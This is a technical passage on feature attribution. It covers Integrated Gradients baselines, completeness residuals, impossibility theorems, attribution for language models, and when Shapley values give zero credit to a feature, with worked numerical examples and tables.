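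They defend completeness as a check that the method's accounting is comprehensive, and consider it most useful when people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium, and not just to pick the most likely label. *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* adds that a user can interpret a complete score without comparing it to scores for other inputs, because its size is relative to a known change in output.

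### The same prediction from different baselines

Take $f = x_1x_2$ at the input $(2, 3)$, where the output is 6. With baseline $(0, 0)$, the points on the line are $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient for $x_1$ is the current value of $x_2$, and vice versa, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha\, d\alpha = 3, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 3 .$$

With baseline $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1, the points are $(1 + \alpha, 1 + 2\alpha)$ and

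$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 1\int_0^1 (1 + 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 2, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 2\int_0^1 (1 + \alpha)\, d\alpha = 3 .$$

Two more baselines give even more different results:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (4, 1) | 4 | −4 | 6 | 2 |

The axiom holds in every row, but the scores differ. The features have equal scores in the first row, $x_2$ has the higher score in the second, $x_1$ receives the whole total in the third, and $x_1$ has a negative score in the last. Each row is correct for its own comparison, because each compares the input with a different reference point.

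Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image for an image classifier. That advice doesn't settle the choice between $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, because both have an output of zero. As the third row illustrates, any feature whose value equals its baseline value gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it, because $x_i - x_i' = 0$. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore gets a score of zero.

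*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) applies this to medicine. Its ideal baseline is a counterfactual version of the patient's data with the disease removed and everything else unchanged. Integrated Gradients then gives nonzero scores only to the diseased parts. This helps to locate the disease, but it would hide a model's reliance on, say, a hospital's label in the corner of a scan, because the label would be the same in both images.

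### Why averaging absolute scores loses the sum

SHAP scores average to zero over a dataset, as they did for the XOR coins. Averaging their absolute values instead gives a global ranking, but these averages no longer add up to a meaningful total.

Suppose two independent features are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the model is $3X_1 + X_2$. The SHAP scores are $3X_1$ and $X_2$, so their average absolute values are 3 and 1. These add up to 4, which is neither the prediction's average distance from its mean (3) nor its variance (10). When the features have opposite signs, the scores partly cancel in the prediction (3 and −1 make 2), but their absolute values still add up to 4. A chart that showed these averages as 75% and 25% would show shares of a number with no clear meaning. The features' shares of the variance are 90% and 10%.

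Averaging also loses information about direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small on a sentiment task, then intervened on those features to measure their effects. Scores for individual examples predicted the direction of the effects better than globally averaged scores did. Their apparent advantage in picking out important features came from which features were active in an example, not from better causal ranking.

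### Completeness against local behavior

Users often want to know what would happen if a feature changed slightly. A piecewise-linear model follows one linear formula in each region of the input space, so it responds to small changes in the same way throughout a region. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) therefore require the scores to be the same throughout a region, a condition they call *weak dependence*. They proved that no saliency map (one score per input feature) can in general satisfy both this condition and completeness, which they define broadly to mean that the output can be recovered from the scores and the input.

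In their example, the model is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives these scores:

| Input | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs are in the region where the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$, but the ranking reverses between the first and the last. The line from the baseline starts in the other region, and the scores include the changes in output along that part of the line.

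Srinivas and Fleuret trace the conflict to having too few scores. A linear model with $D$ features has $D$ weights and a constant, and $D$ scores can't represent them all. Their solution, full-gradients, also assigns scores to the constants inside the network, known as biases. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, full-gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to a bias and nothing to the feature, whereas Integrated Gradients assigned all of it to the feature. The full set of scores sums exactly to the output and reflects the local behavior correctly, but the feature scores alone no longer add up to the output.

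Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues went further in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) and asked whether any rule could let a user infer local behavior from complete scores. The one-feature case shows the main idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and consider three models that all output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. At the input, the first is rising, the second is flat, and the third is falling after a peak somewhere before 2. Completeness forces the score to be 1 for all three, so a rule that uses only the score has to treat all three the same way. If it answers "rising" with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ for the rising model and $1 - p$ for the falling one. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a guess made without the score.

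The theorem extends this to many features for methods that are complete and *linear*, meaning that the scores for a sum of simpler models can be worked out from the scores for its parts. The theorem covers both Integrated Gradients and SHAP. It also requires a class of models rich enough that two of them can differ near the input and make up for the difference elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily meet. For any rule that infers local behavior from the scores, the class then contains models on which the rule does no better than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to finding spurious features (ones a model shouldn't rely on) and to recourse (advising people what to change to get a different decision).

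The theorem limits what a user can conclude from scores that meet completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable demands at once, which isn't quite right because Integrated Gradients meets both. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the scores are misleading for a typical trained network, and it doesn't apply if the user knows enough about the model's form. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, so dividing by $x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]$ recovers the exact slope $w_i$ whenever that difference isn't zero. The theorem also doesn't show that the scores are wrong for what they do measure. In the three-model example, moving from 0 to 2 does raise the output by 1.

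Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. In the example, evaluating the model at 2 and 2.01 would almost always answer the question.

One response is to give up completeness. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a method satisfies completeness, linearity and a continuity condition, and gives unused features a score of zero, its scores must be close to the gradient times the distance from the baseline when the model is nearly linear. They consider these axioms too restrictive and keep only linearity. Their simplest alternative scores a feature by averaging the output over all values of the other features. For $x_1x_2$ on the unit square, this gives $x_1/2$ and $x_2/2$, which add up to twice the output at $(0.5, 0.5)$. But if the model uses only one feature, that feature's score is just the output, which gives no more information about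 the local slope than a complete score does.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give a better answer in *Matryoshka attribution*. Their method learns an order of importance for a language model's internal components by directly minimizing a loss that the user chooses. They point out that the theorem doesn't apply, partly because adding a constant to every score leaves the order unchanged, so the scores don't have to meet the axioms. That alone would achieve little, since adding 1 to every Integrated Gradients score also breaks completeness and adds no information. The more important reason, as they say, is that the method optimizes the task the user cares about.

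### Prompts and language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. An analyst therefore has to decide first which output to explain and which tokens can get credit. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" into French. If every earlier token can get credit, the generated words "Le chien est" get much of the credit for "noir". If only the prompt can get credit and the generated words are held fixed, most of it goes to "black". Both sets of scores can be complete, but the second adds up only to the prompt's contribution given the words already generated. Across 120 questions, with all tokens eligible, the model's own output got 29% of the credit and the question got 25%. Nguyen warns against concluding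 from such figures that the prompt didn't matter.

*DeltaTrace* (2026) fixes a response, measures how much its log-probability changes when a filler token replaces all the selected prompt tokens, and divides that change among those tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead removes the information from one prompt token at a time and records the change in log-probability. Because these are leave-one-out scores, they need not add up to the effect of removing all the tokens.

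Software approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients with a sum over a finite number of steps, so the scores may not add up to the exact total. The difference is called the *completeness residual*. For $x_1x_2$ at $(2, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, the exact total is 6, but taking the gradient at the end of each step gives scores that add up to 6.3 with 20 steps and 6.02 with 300. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves completeness up to an error of this kind for models that generate text by refining a whole sequence in stages.

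More steps don't always help. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, and the choice can switch abruptly along the line from the baseline. Gradients miss any jump this causes in the output. If a function is 0 up to some point and 1 after it, its gradient is zero everywhere except at that point, so the Integrated Gradients scores sum to 0 instead of 1. Nguyen found a large residual in such a model, and holding the routing fixed reduced it substantially. Nguyen also found that a small residual and good results on tests that remove high-scoring tokens don't always go together. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a measure of a language model's uncertainty, reports the residual as a separate check and tries three baselines for the same prompts.

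A further problem is that chatbots usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) study Shapley values in this setting. They asked GPT-4.1 mini for the likely disease given a list of a patient's symptoms. They defined the value of a subset of symptoms as the similarity between the model's answer for that subset and its answer for the full list.

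If the software queries the model again each time it needs $v(S)$, the values can differ and no longer cancel in the telescoping sum. With two symptoms, $v(\{1\})$ enters the first symptom's score with weight $+1/2$ and the second's with weight $-1/2$. If the value is 0.8 on one query and 0.6 on the next, the sum is off by 0.1. Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it restores the axiom exactly and, for ten symptoms, reduces the number of queries from 10,240 to 1,024. But Naudot and colleagues point out that users may then think the model is more predictable than it is, because the scores are based on one set of stored answers and another run could give others.

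Averaging several answers per subset makes the scores more stable but doesn't make the sum exact. The remaining gap is sampling error, since the axiom holds for the expected values. Similar noise appears in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which tests a fast estimator of Shapley values for a model that takes images and text. Even the scores from Kernel SHAP, the slower method used for comparison, had nonzero gaps when the feature sets were evaluated again, though each score was computed from 1,500 sets.

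Scoring the probability of a fixed response, as *DeltaTrace* does, avoids the randomness of picking tokens, but the probabilities themselves can vary between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation on several types of processor, separately from any effect of the sampling settings, and found that it was sometimes large enough to change which token ranked higher. Exact sums therefore also require storing the computed probabilities.

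## Zero credit for a feature that adds nothing to any set

Sum-to-total fixes how much credit there is, but not which features get it. An equal split satisfies it even when half the features are random noise. The null-independence axiom rules that out. A feature $i$ is null-independent if

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}.$$

With $n$ features, this is $2^{n-1}$ separate conditions, one for each set that $i$ could join. Pries and colleagues note that a column with the same value in every row meets them all, because the value gives no information about $Y$. A coin flip unrelated to the target and all the other features also meets them.

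The axiom has two directions:

- **Null features get zero:** if a feature is null-independent, its score is zero.
- **Only null features get zero:** if a feature's score is zero, it is null-independent.

The first direction prevents a method from giving credit to noise, and the second prevents it from overlooking a useful feature. The null player axiom of game theory includes only the first direction.

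### Proofs for the Shapley value

The Shapley value is a weighted average of gains,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_S\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where every weight $w_S$ is positive. If $i$ is null-independent, every bracket is zero, so $\phi_i = 0$. This proves the first direction for any value function.

For the second direction, suppose that $v$ never falls as features are added, so no gain is negative. If $i$ had a positive gain for even one set $S^*$, then

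$$\phi_i \;\ge\; w_{S^*}\big[v(S^* \cup \{i\}) - v(S^*)\big] \;>\; 0 .$$

A score of zero therefore means that every gain is zero.

The argument applies to the score of Pries and colleagues because the BP dependency never falls, which is easy to show for discrete variables. For given values $x_S$, the probability $p(y \mid x_S)$ is an average of the probabilities $p(y \mid x_S, x_i)$ over the possible values of feature $i$. The absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values, so

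$$\big|p(y \mid x_S) - p(y)\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|p(y \mid x_S, X_i) - p(y)\big| \;\Big|\; x_S\Big].$$

Summing over $y$ and averaging over $x_S$ gives $v(S) \le v(S \cup \{i\})$. Berkelmans and colleagues prove more generally that replacing variables with any function of them never raises the dependency. Mutual information and the share of variance also never fall when a feature is added.

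The second direction guarantees only that a useful feature scores above zero. With 20 features, the weight of one particular set of nine others is about 1 in 1.8 million. A feature that helps only when added to that set could score too close to zero for any estimate from data to tell the difference.

### Other scores that give null features zero

Any *linear* score that gives null features zero must be a weighted sum of gains, a result that *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) uses. The proof is short. A linear score multiplies each set's worth by a fixed coefficient, $\sum_T c_T\, v(T)$. For a null-independent feature, $v(S)$ and $v(S \cup \{i\})$ are the same number, so that number enters the score with coefficient $c_S + c_{S \cup \{i\}}$. The score is zero for every such value function only if these coefficients cancel, so $c_S = -c_{S \cup \{i\}}$. The score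 is then

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} c_{S \cup \{i\}}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

If all the weights are positive and $v$ never falls when a feature is added, the second direction also holds, so a feature that scores zero adds nothing to any set. The Banzhaf value has positive weights, so it satisfies both directions for such $v$. The leave-one-out score puts all its weight on the set of all other features, so it gives zero to each of two identical features.

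Nonlinear scores can also satisfy this axiom. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) scores a feature by its largest gain over all sets. If adding a feature never lowers $v$, the largest gain is zero only if every gain is zero, so a feature scores zero exactly when it adds nothing to any set. *MinShap* (2026) uses the smallest gain instead, so a single zero gain makes the score zero. Each XOR coin therefore scores zero, because it adds nothing when it joins first.

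### Gains that cancel

If $v$ can fall, positive and negative gains can cancel. This can happen with SHAP, where $v(S)$ is the model's average output given the known features. Suppose the features are two independent fair coins, coded 0 and 1, and the model's outputs are:

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 3 | 0 |

For the input $(1, 1)$, the average output is 1 when neither feature is known, 1.5 when only $x_1$ is known, 0.5 when only $x_2$ is known, and 0 when both are known. Feature 1 contributes $+0.5$ if it is added first and $-0.5$ if it is added second, which average to a SHAP score of zero. But changing $x_1$ from 1 to 0 would change the output from 0 to 1. So a SHAP score of zero does not prove that the model ignores a feature, even for that one prediction.

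Raskutti and colleagues make the same point about causal Shapley values, whose value function is the model's average output when someone sets the features in $S$ to given values. They know of no general condition that prevents cancellation, and no evidence that it is common. Near-cancellation also makes an influential feature look unimportant, and unlike exact cancellation, it doesn't require a numerical coincidence like the one in the table.

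Adding a feature can also lower a global value function if the function measures how well a particular learning algorithm performs. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, trained a decision tree on 100 examples with ten binary features. The target depended on whether the number of ones among five of them was odd, and the other five were random. The tree was wrong on 50% of test cases, no better than guessing. After a search that dropped features one at a time, the error was 0%. If $v$ is the accuracy of such a tree, adding at least one of the random features to some set lowers $v$. That feature isn't null-independent even though it carries no information, so the axiom doesn't require its score to be zero.

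### Why independence isn't enough

A feature that is independent of $Y$ meets the condition for the empty set, but the other $2^{n-1} - 1$ conditions can still fail. For example, each of the XOR coins is independent of $Y$ but not null-independent.

The converse does hold for the BP dependency. If $i$ is null-independent, then $v(\{i\}) = v(\varnothing) = 0$, and the BP dependency is zero only under independence. Pries and colleagues derive this from a lower bound on their scores, $\phi_i \ge v(\{i\})/n$. They obtain the bound by keeping only the gain from the feature joining first. The bound also guarantees that a fully informative feature among ten scores at least 0.1, however many of the others overlap with it.

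Testing features one at a time can therefore rule out null-independence but never confirm it. *MinShap* avoids this problem by assuming null monotonicity: if a feature adds nothing to some set, it adds nothing to any larger set. Under this assumption, a feature that adds nothing to the empty set adds nothing to any set, so independence and null-independence are equivalent. The XOR coins violate the assumption, as does any feature that is useful only in combination with others.

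### The 1994 definition of an irrelevant feature

Machine learning researchers had a similar concept decades earlier. John and colleagues tested four existing definitions of relevance on an example they call Correlated XOR. It has five binary features, and $Y$ is the exclusive-or of $X_1$ and $X_2$. $X_4$ is always the opposite of $X_2$, and $X_5$ of $X_3$. The eight possible combinations are equally likely.

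| A feature is relevant if ... | Relevant features |
|---|---|
| it appears in every logical formula for the target | $X_1$ |
| it is dependent on the target | none |
| it changes the joint probabilities of the target and the other features | all five |
| it changes the target's probabilities when all other features are known | $X_1$ |

None of these definitions separates $X_2$ and $X_4$, either of which can complete the XOR, from $X_3$ and $X_5$, which are useless. John and colleagues therefore proposed two degrees of relevance. A feature is *strongly relevant* if it changes the probabilities of $Y$ when all the other features are known. It is *weakly relevant* if it changes them only when some smaller set of the other features is known. Otherwise, it is *irrelevant*. In the example, only $X_1$ is strongly relevant. $X_2$ and $X_4$ are weakly relevant because they are interchangeable, and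 $X_3$ and $X_5$ are irrelevant.

An irrelevant feature in this sense is *conditionally independent* of the target given every set of other features, so it adds no information about $Y$ once those features are known. This is null-independence expressed in probabilities instead of a value function. The Shapley values match the classification. A set is worth 1 if it contains $X_1$ and at least one of $X_2$ and $X_4$, and 0 otherwise, as in the example of the beetle's temperature and two mutations. The scores are 2/3 for $X_1$, 1/6 each for $X_2$ and $X_4$, and 0 for $X_3$ and $X_5$. Leave-one-out scores are zero for every feature except $X_1$, so they detect only strong relevance.

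John and colleagues also give a practical reason to check every set. Analysts often encode a variable such as color as four columns that each indicate one of four colors. Any three columns determine the fourth, so each column adds nothing to the set of all other features. If we checked only that set, we would call all four columns irrelevant, even if color determined the target.

### "Adds nothing" depends on the value function

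Null-independence matches the 1994 definition exactly when $v$ is mutual information divided by entropy. The gain from adding feature $i$ is then

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = \frac{I(X_i; Y \mid X_S)}{H(Y)},$$

where the numerator is the information that $X_i$ gives about $Y$ when $X_S$ is already known. It is zero exactly when $X_i$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $X_S$.

For the share of variance, the gain is

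$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S, X_i] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]\big)^2\Big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

which is zero whenever learning $X_i$ leaves the mean of $Y$ unchanged. This is a weaker condition. The coin that changed only the spread of $Y$ is null-independent here, although it is clearly not independent of $Y$.

*Sensitivity Measures Based on Scoring Functions* (Fissler and Pesenti, 2022) extends this to other summaries of $Y$, such as the median or a high percentile. It measures the value of information by how much it reduces the expected loss, using a loss that only the correct summary minimizes. It proves that this value never falls as information is added, and that it stays the same only if the added information leaves the summary unchanged. Both directions of the axiom therefore hold for the Shapley value with any of these value functions,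 but which features count as null depends on the summary.

In one example, $Y = X_1 + X_2$, where the two features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so each explains half the variance of $Y$. If the dataset records only the absolute values $|X_1|$ and $|X_2|$, they explain none of the variance, separately or together, because each sign is still equally likely to be plus or minus and the mean of $Y$ stays at 0. Both absolute values are therefore null-independent for the share of variance explained, even though knowing them narrows $Y$ to at most four values.

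In another of their examples, an insurance claim is small with probability 90% and large otherwise. The dataset records what each kind of claim would cost, but not which kind will occur. The cost of a small claim is null-independent if the insurer wants to predict the 95th percentile, because small claims fill only the lowest 90% of outcomes, but not if the insurer wants to predict the average claim.

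The choice of $v$ also matters when explaining models. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* notes that a feature the model ignores is always null-independent if $v$ fills in missing values without regard to the known ones. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) uses two correlated features to show that such a feature may not be null-independent under SHAP's conditional average.

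### A blind spot of the BP dependency

The BP dependency compares whole distributions, so it might seem to detect everything that mutual information does. For a single set of features it does, since both are zero only under independence. For gains it doesn't. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair coins, and let the probability that $Y = 0$ be:

| $P(Y = 0)$ | $X_2 = 0$ | $X_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
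| $X_1 = 0$ | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| $X_1 = 1$ | 1/8 | 7/8 |

Because $Y$ is binary and equals 0 half the time, the BP dependency is twice the average distance of $P(Y = 0)$ from 1/2. Each row averages to 1/2, so $X_1$ alone scores 0. Learning $X_2$ moves the probability to 1/4 or 3/4, a distance of 1/4, so $X_2$ alone scores 1/2. With both features known, the distance is 1/8 in half the cases and 3/8 in the other half. The average is still 1/4, so the pair also scores 1/2.

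$X_1$ therefore adds nothing to either set, and its score is exactly zero. But it does change the odds. When $X_2 = 1$, the odds that $Y = 0$ are 3 to 1. Learning $X_1$ changes them to 5 to 3 or 7 to 1. The other two value functions both detect this:

| | BP dependency | Mutual information / entropy | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of $X_1$ alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worth of $X_2$ alone | 0.500 | 0.189 | 0.250 |
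| Worth of both | 0.500 | 0.251 | 0.313 |
| Shapley value of $X_1$ | 0 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Shapley value of $X_2$ | 0.500 | 0.220 | 0.281 |

Since $Y$ has an entropy of one bit, the mutual information score of $X_1$ is about 0.03 bits. The share of variance detects any dependence on the features when the target is 0 or 1, because the mean of such a target determines its whole distribution.

The zero follows from the inequality used to prove that the BP dependency never falls. The two sides are equal when all the differences $p(y \mid x_S, x_i) - p(y)$ have the same sign. Here $X_1$ moves the probability closer to 1/2 or further from it, but never across it. In general, the BP dependency does not increase when new information leaves the probability of every outcome on the same side of its overall value $p(y)$.

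This may not matter if the user only has to guess $Y$. The best guess is right 75% of the time with $X_2$ alone and 75% of the time with both features, so $X_1$ doesn't help. It would help someone who sets insurance premiums or places bets, because they need the probabilities themselves. And the excuse works only when the two outcomes are equally likely. Suppose instead that $P(Y = 1)$ is:

| $P(Y = 1)$ | $X_2 = 0$ | $X_2 = 1$ |
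|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = 0$ | 20% | 40% |
| $X_1 = 1$ | 0% | 60% |

The probability is 30% overall and in each row. Once $X_2$ is known, learning $X_1$ never moves the probability across 30%, so $X_1$ again gets exactly zero. Yet adding $X_1$ raises the accuracy of the best guess from 70% to 75%.

Pries and colleagues discuss a similar dataset, which they call a "counterintuitive dependency case". It has the same probabilities as the first example when $X_2 = 1$, but $P(Y = 0)$ is 1/4 when $X_2 = 0$, whatever $X_1$ is. As in the first example, the pair is worth no more than $X_2$ alone. However, $X_1$ alone is now worth 1/8, because $P(Y = 0)$ is 7/16 or 9/16 depending on its value, and this gives it a Shapley value of 1/16. Pries and colleagues say they are unsure how the effect influences their scores, and suggest a different distance between distributions or a conditional version of the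 dependency as possible remedies.

The two examples above contradict Pries and colleagues' interpretation of their theorem, which is that a feature with a score of zero has no effect on the target. The examples are consistent with the theorem itself, because $X_1$ is null-independent under the BP dependency.

### Reasons to want the axiom

The usual argument for this rule is fairness. *Axiomatization of an importance index for k-ary games* (2017) argues that an attribute with no influence on the value function should have no importance. Pries and colleagues add that giving zero to a feature that contributes to at least one set would be just as unfair.

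Giving credit to a feature that adds nothing leaves less for the others. If an analyst adds eight random columns to the XOR coins, splitting the total equally among all features cuts each coin's score from 1/2 to 1/10. The Shapley value leaves both at 1/2. A null-independent feature never changes $v$, so inserting it anywhere in an order doesn't change the gains of the other features. An analyst can therefore include a column that might be noise, because if it is, the other scores stay the same. This holds when $v$ is computed from the true probabilities, but in a small sample even noise can appear informative.

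An analyst can also safely remove all the null-independent features together, because dropping one leaves $v$ unchanged whichever others have already gone. A leave-one-out score of zero does not guarantee this, since either of two identical features is safe to drop but dropping both can lose the information they share. How safe the removal is depends on the value function. With mutual information, it leaves the probabilities of $Y$ unchanged, but with the BP dependency it can lose the information that $X_1$ gave in the examples above.

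Removing features can also make models simpler. In an experiment by John and colleagues on credit card applications, selecting features shrank a decision tree from 44 nodes to 16 and slightly improved its accuracy. On most of their datasets, accuracy didn't change significantly. They looked for features that a tree could do without, which is a looser test than null-independence, which applies only to features that add nothing to any set.

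The axiom is weak mainly because it applies only to features that add exactly nothing, which are probably rare in real data. A feature that adds almost nothing can get a high score without violating it. The rule that Kumar and colleagues describe, which divides the total equally among all features that aren't null-independent, would give a full share to a feature whose largest gain is one millionth. The Shapley value would give that feature at most one millionth, because it is an average of the feature's gains.

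A low score, however, doesn't show that a feature adds little. Pries and colleagues warn against automatically discarding low-scoring features, because they may be useful in combination with others. In the earlier example, each of the 20 coins scores only 0.05, so dropping every feature that scores below 0.1 would remove all the information about the target.

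## Which kind of irrelevance should receive zero

Many features that seem irrelevant are not null-independent. One is the unused $X_3$ in the earlier example from Il Idrissi and colleagues, where $Y = X_1 + X_2$ and $X_3$ has a correlation of $\rho$ with $X_1$. All three features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and $X_2$ is independent of the other two. $X_3$ is useless to someone who knows $X_1$ and $X_2$, but someone who doesn't know $X_1$ can use $X_3$ to estimate it. $X_3$ therefore adds information to some sets of features and gets a positive Shapley value. Whether that is a mistake depends on what a score of zero is supposed to mean.

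### Five rules for zero

Researchers use at least five rules, and each fits a different question.

- **Independence from the target.** A feature gets zero if it tells nothing about $Y$ on its own. This answers whether a measurement has any link to the outcome. Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and colleagues want every feature without such a link to get zero.
- **Conditional independence given all other features.** A feature gets zero if it adds nothing once all the others are known. This answers whether an analyst can drop it and keep the rest. Reyero Lobo and colleagues defend this rule, and leave-one-out scores come closest to it.
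- **The model ignores it.** A feature gets zero if changing that input alone never changes the prediction. This answers what a particular model uses, which is the aim of Integrated Gradients.
- **No causal effect.** A feature gets zero if setting it to a different value would leave the distribution of $Y$ the same. This is the rule for someone deciding what to change in the world.
- **Null-independence.** A feature gets zero if it adds nothing to any set. This answers whether it could help in any combination, and it is the rule of Pries and colleagues.

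Three small cases show how the rules differ. In the first, the unused $X_3$ above is assumed to be correlated with $X_1$ because they share a cause. In the second, a hospital weighs patients in their wheelchairs. $X_1$ is the scale reading, $X_2$ is the wheelchair's weight, and the target is the patient's own weight, so $Y = X_1 - X_2$. The wheelchair's weight is independent of the patient's, but the model needs it to correct the reading. The third, from *MinShap*, is a causal chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, where every step adds independent noise.

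| Rule | Unused $X_3$ | Wheelchair weight | First link of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the target | credit | zero | credit |
| Conditional independence | zero | credit | zero |
| The best model ignores it | zero | credit | zero |
| No causal effect | zero | zero | credit |
| Null-independence | credit | credit | credit |

Under null-independence, features get credit in all three cases because a zero requires meeting many conditions. With mutual information as the value function, independence from the target and conditional independence given all the other features are only two of those conditions, and a feature can meet both without being null-independent. In the Correlated XOR example, $X_2$ meets both, but adding it to $X_1$ alone completes the XOR.

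Raskutti and colleagues match these rules to definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires a model's predictions to be independent of a protected attribute such as race, while counterfactual fairness requires the attribute to have no causal effect on the predictions. A lending model that does not use race as an input but relies on postcodes can still make predictions that differ systematically by race.

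### When the rules agree

Raskutti and colleagues also prove conditions under which two rules give the same answer. If an experimenter assigns the feature at random, as in a clinical trial, the feature is independent of the target exactly when it has no causal effect on it, because randomization removes every other source of dependence. Their definition of a causal effect compares distributions of $Y$, so under it neither XOR coin has an effect. Setting one coin leaves $Y$ a fair coin flip, even though turning that coin over always changes $Y$. But in their simulations they classify features of this kind as causally relevant, which contradicts the definition.

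If a feature is independent of all the other features, conditional independence implies independence from the target. The XOR coins show that the reverse can fail.

A feature is conditionally independent of $Y$ given the other features exactly when the model does not use it, provided that $Y$ is an exact and sufficiently smooth function of the features, the model is that function, and the feature can still vary once the others are known. An exact copy of another feature violates the last condition. It adds no information about $Y$ beyond the original, but a model can still use both.

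Raskutti and colleagues also consider a predictive rule, under which a feature gets zero if dropping it doesn't raise the lowest error that a chosen class of models can reach. This rule agrees with conditional independence if the loss rewards correct probabilities and the models are flexible enough. Suppose instead that the models are linear, $X_1$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and both $X_2$ and $Y$ equal $X_1^2$. Once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ adds no information about $Y$. But a linear model can't compute the square of $X_1$, so dropping $X_2$ cuts the variance the model explains from 100% to 0%. An analyst therefore needs $X_2$ for linear regression but not for a flexible model.

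To see how much the choice matters in practice, they simulated ten kinds of data, each with six structured features and twelve of pure noise. They measured the fraction of each method's total importance that went to features that are irrelevant under a given rule. On causal chains, SAGE was the worst method at giving zero to features that add nothing beyond the rest. Knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with a synthetic stand-in, gave scores near zero to features that were merely correlated with useful ones, more reliably so in larger samples.

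They found similar disagreements in data on 461 breast tumors. Integrated Gradients gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin, while knockoffs detected no link between it and the tumor type after accounting for the other features. A biologist would want to know about this protein when looking for sharp changes in the model's prediction, but could skip it when looking for unique information.

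### How much credit the unused feature gets

In the opening example, $X_3$ alone explains $\rho^2/2$ of the variance of $Y$. It adds the same amount to $X_2$, and nothing to any set that contains $X_1$. Since $X_3$ comes before $X_1$ in half of all orders, its Shapley value is

$$\phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{2} = \frac{\rho^2}{4} .$$

With $\rho = 0.6$ this is 0.09. The credit comes entirely from $X_1$, which gets 0.41, while $X_2$ keeps its 0.50.

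Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) describe this effect, which specialists call "Shapley's joke", in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*. They work on engineering simulations, where analysts want to know which uncertain inputs they can safely fix at a constant value. A Shapley value of zero identifies such an input, but a positive value doesn't mean that the simulation uses the input, as $X_3$ shows.

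Their alternative, *proportional marginal effects*, starts from the full set and removes features one at a time. Each feature gets the loss in $v$ at the moment it leaves. With $\rho = 0.6$, the six removal orders give these losses:

| Removal order | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
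| 1, 3, 2 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Plain average (Shapley) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Proportional marginal effects | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The plain average is the Shapley value again. Proportional marginal effects use a weighted average that favors orders in which the early removals cost little. If $w(A) = v(N) - v(N \setminus A)$ is the loss from removing the set $A$, the weight of an order $\pi$ is proportional to

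$$\prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1}{w(\{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k\})} .$$

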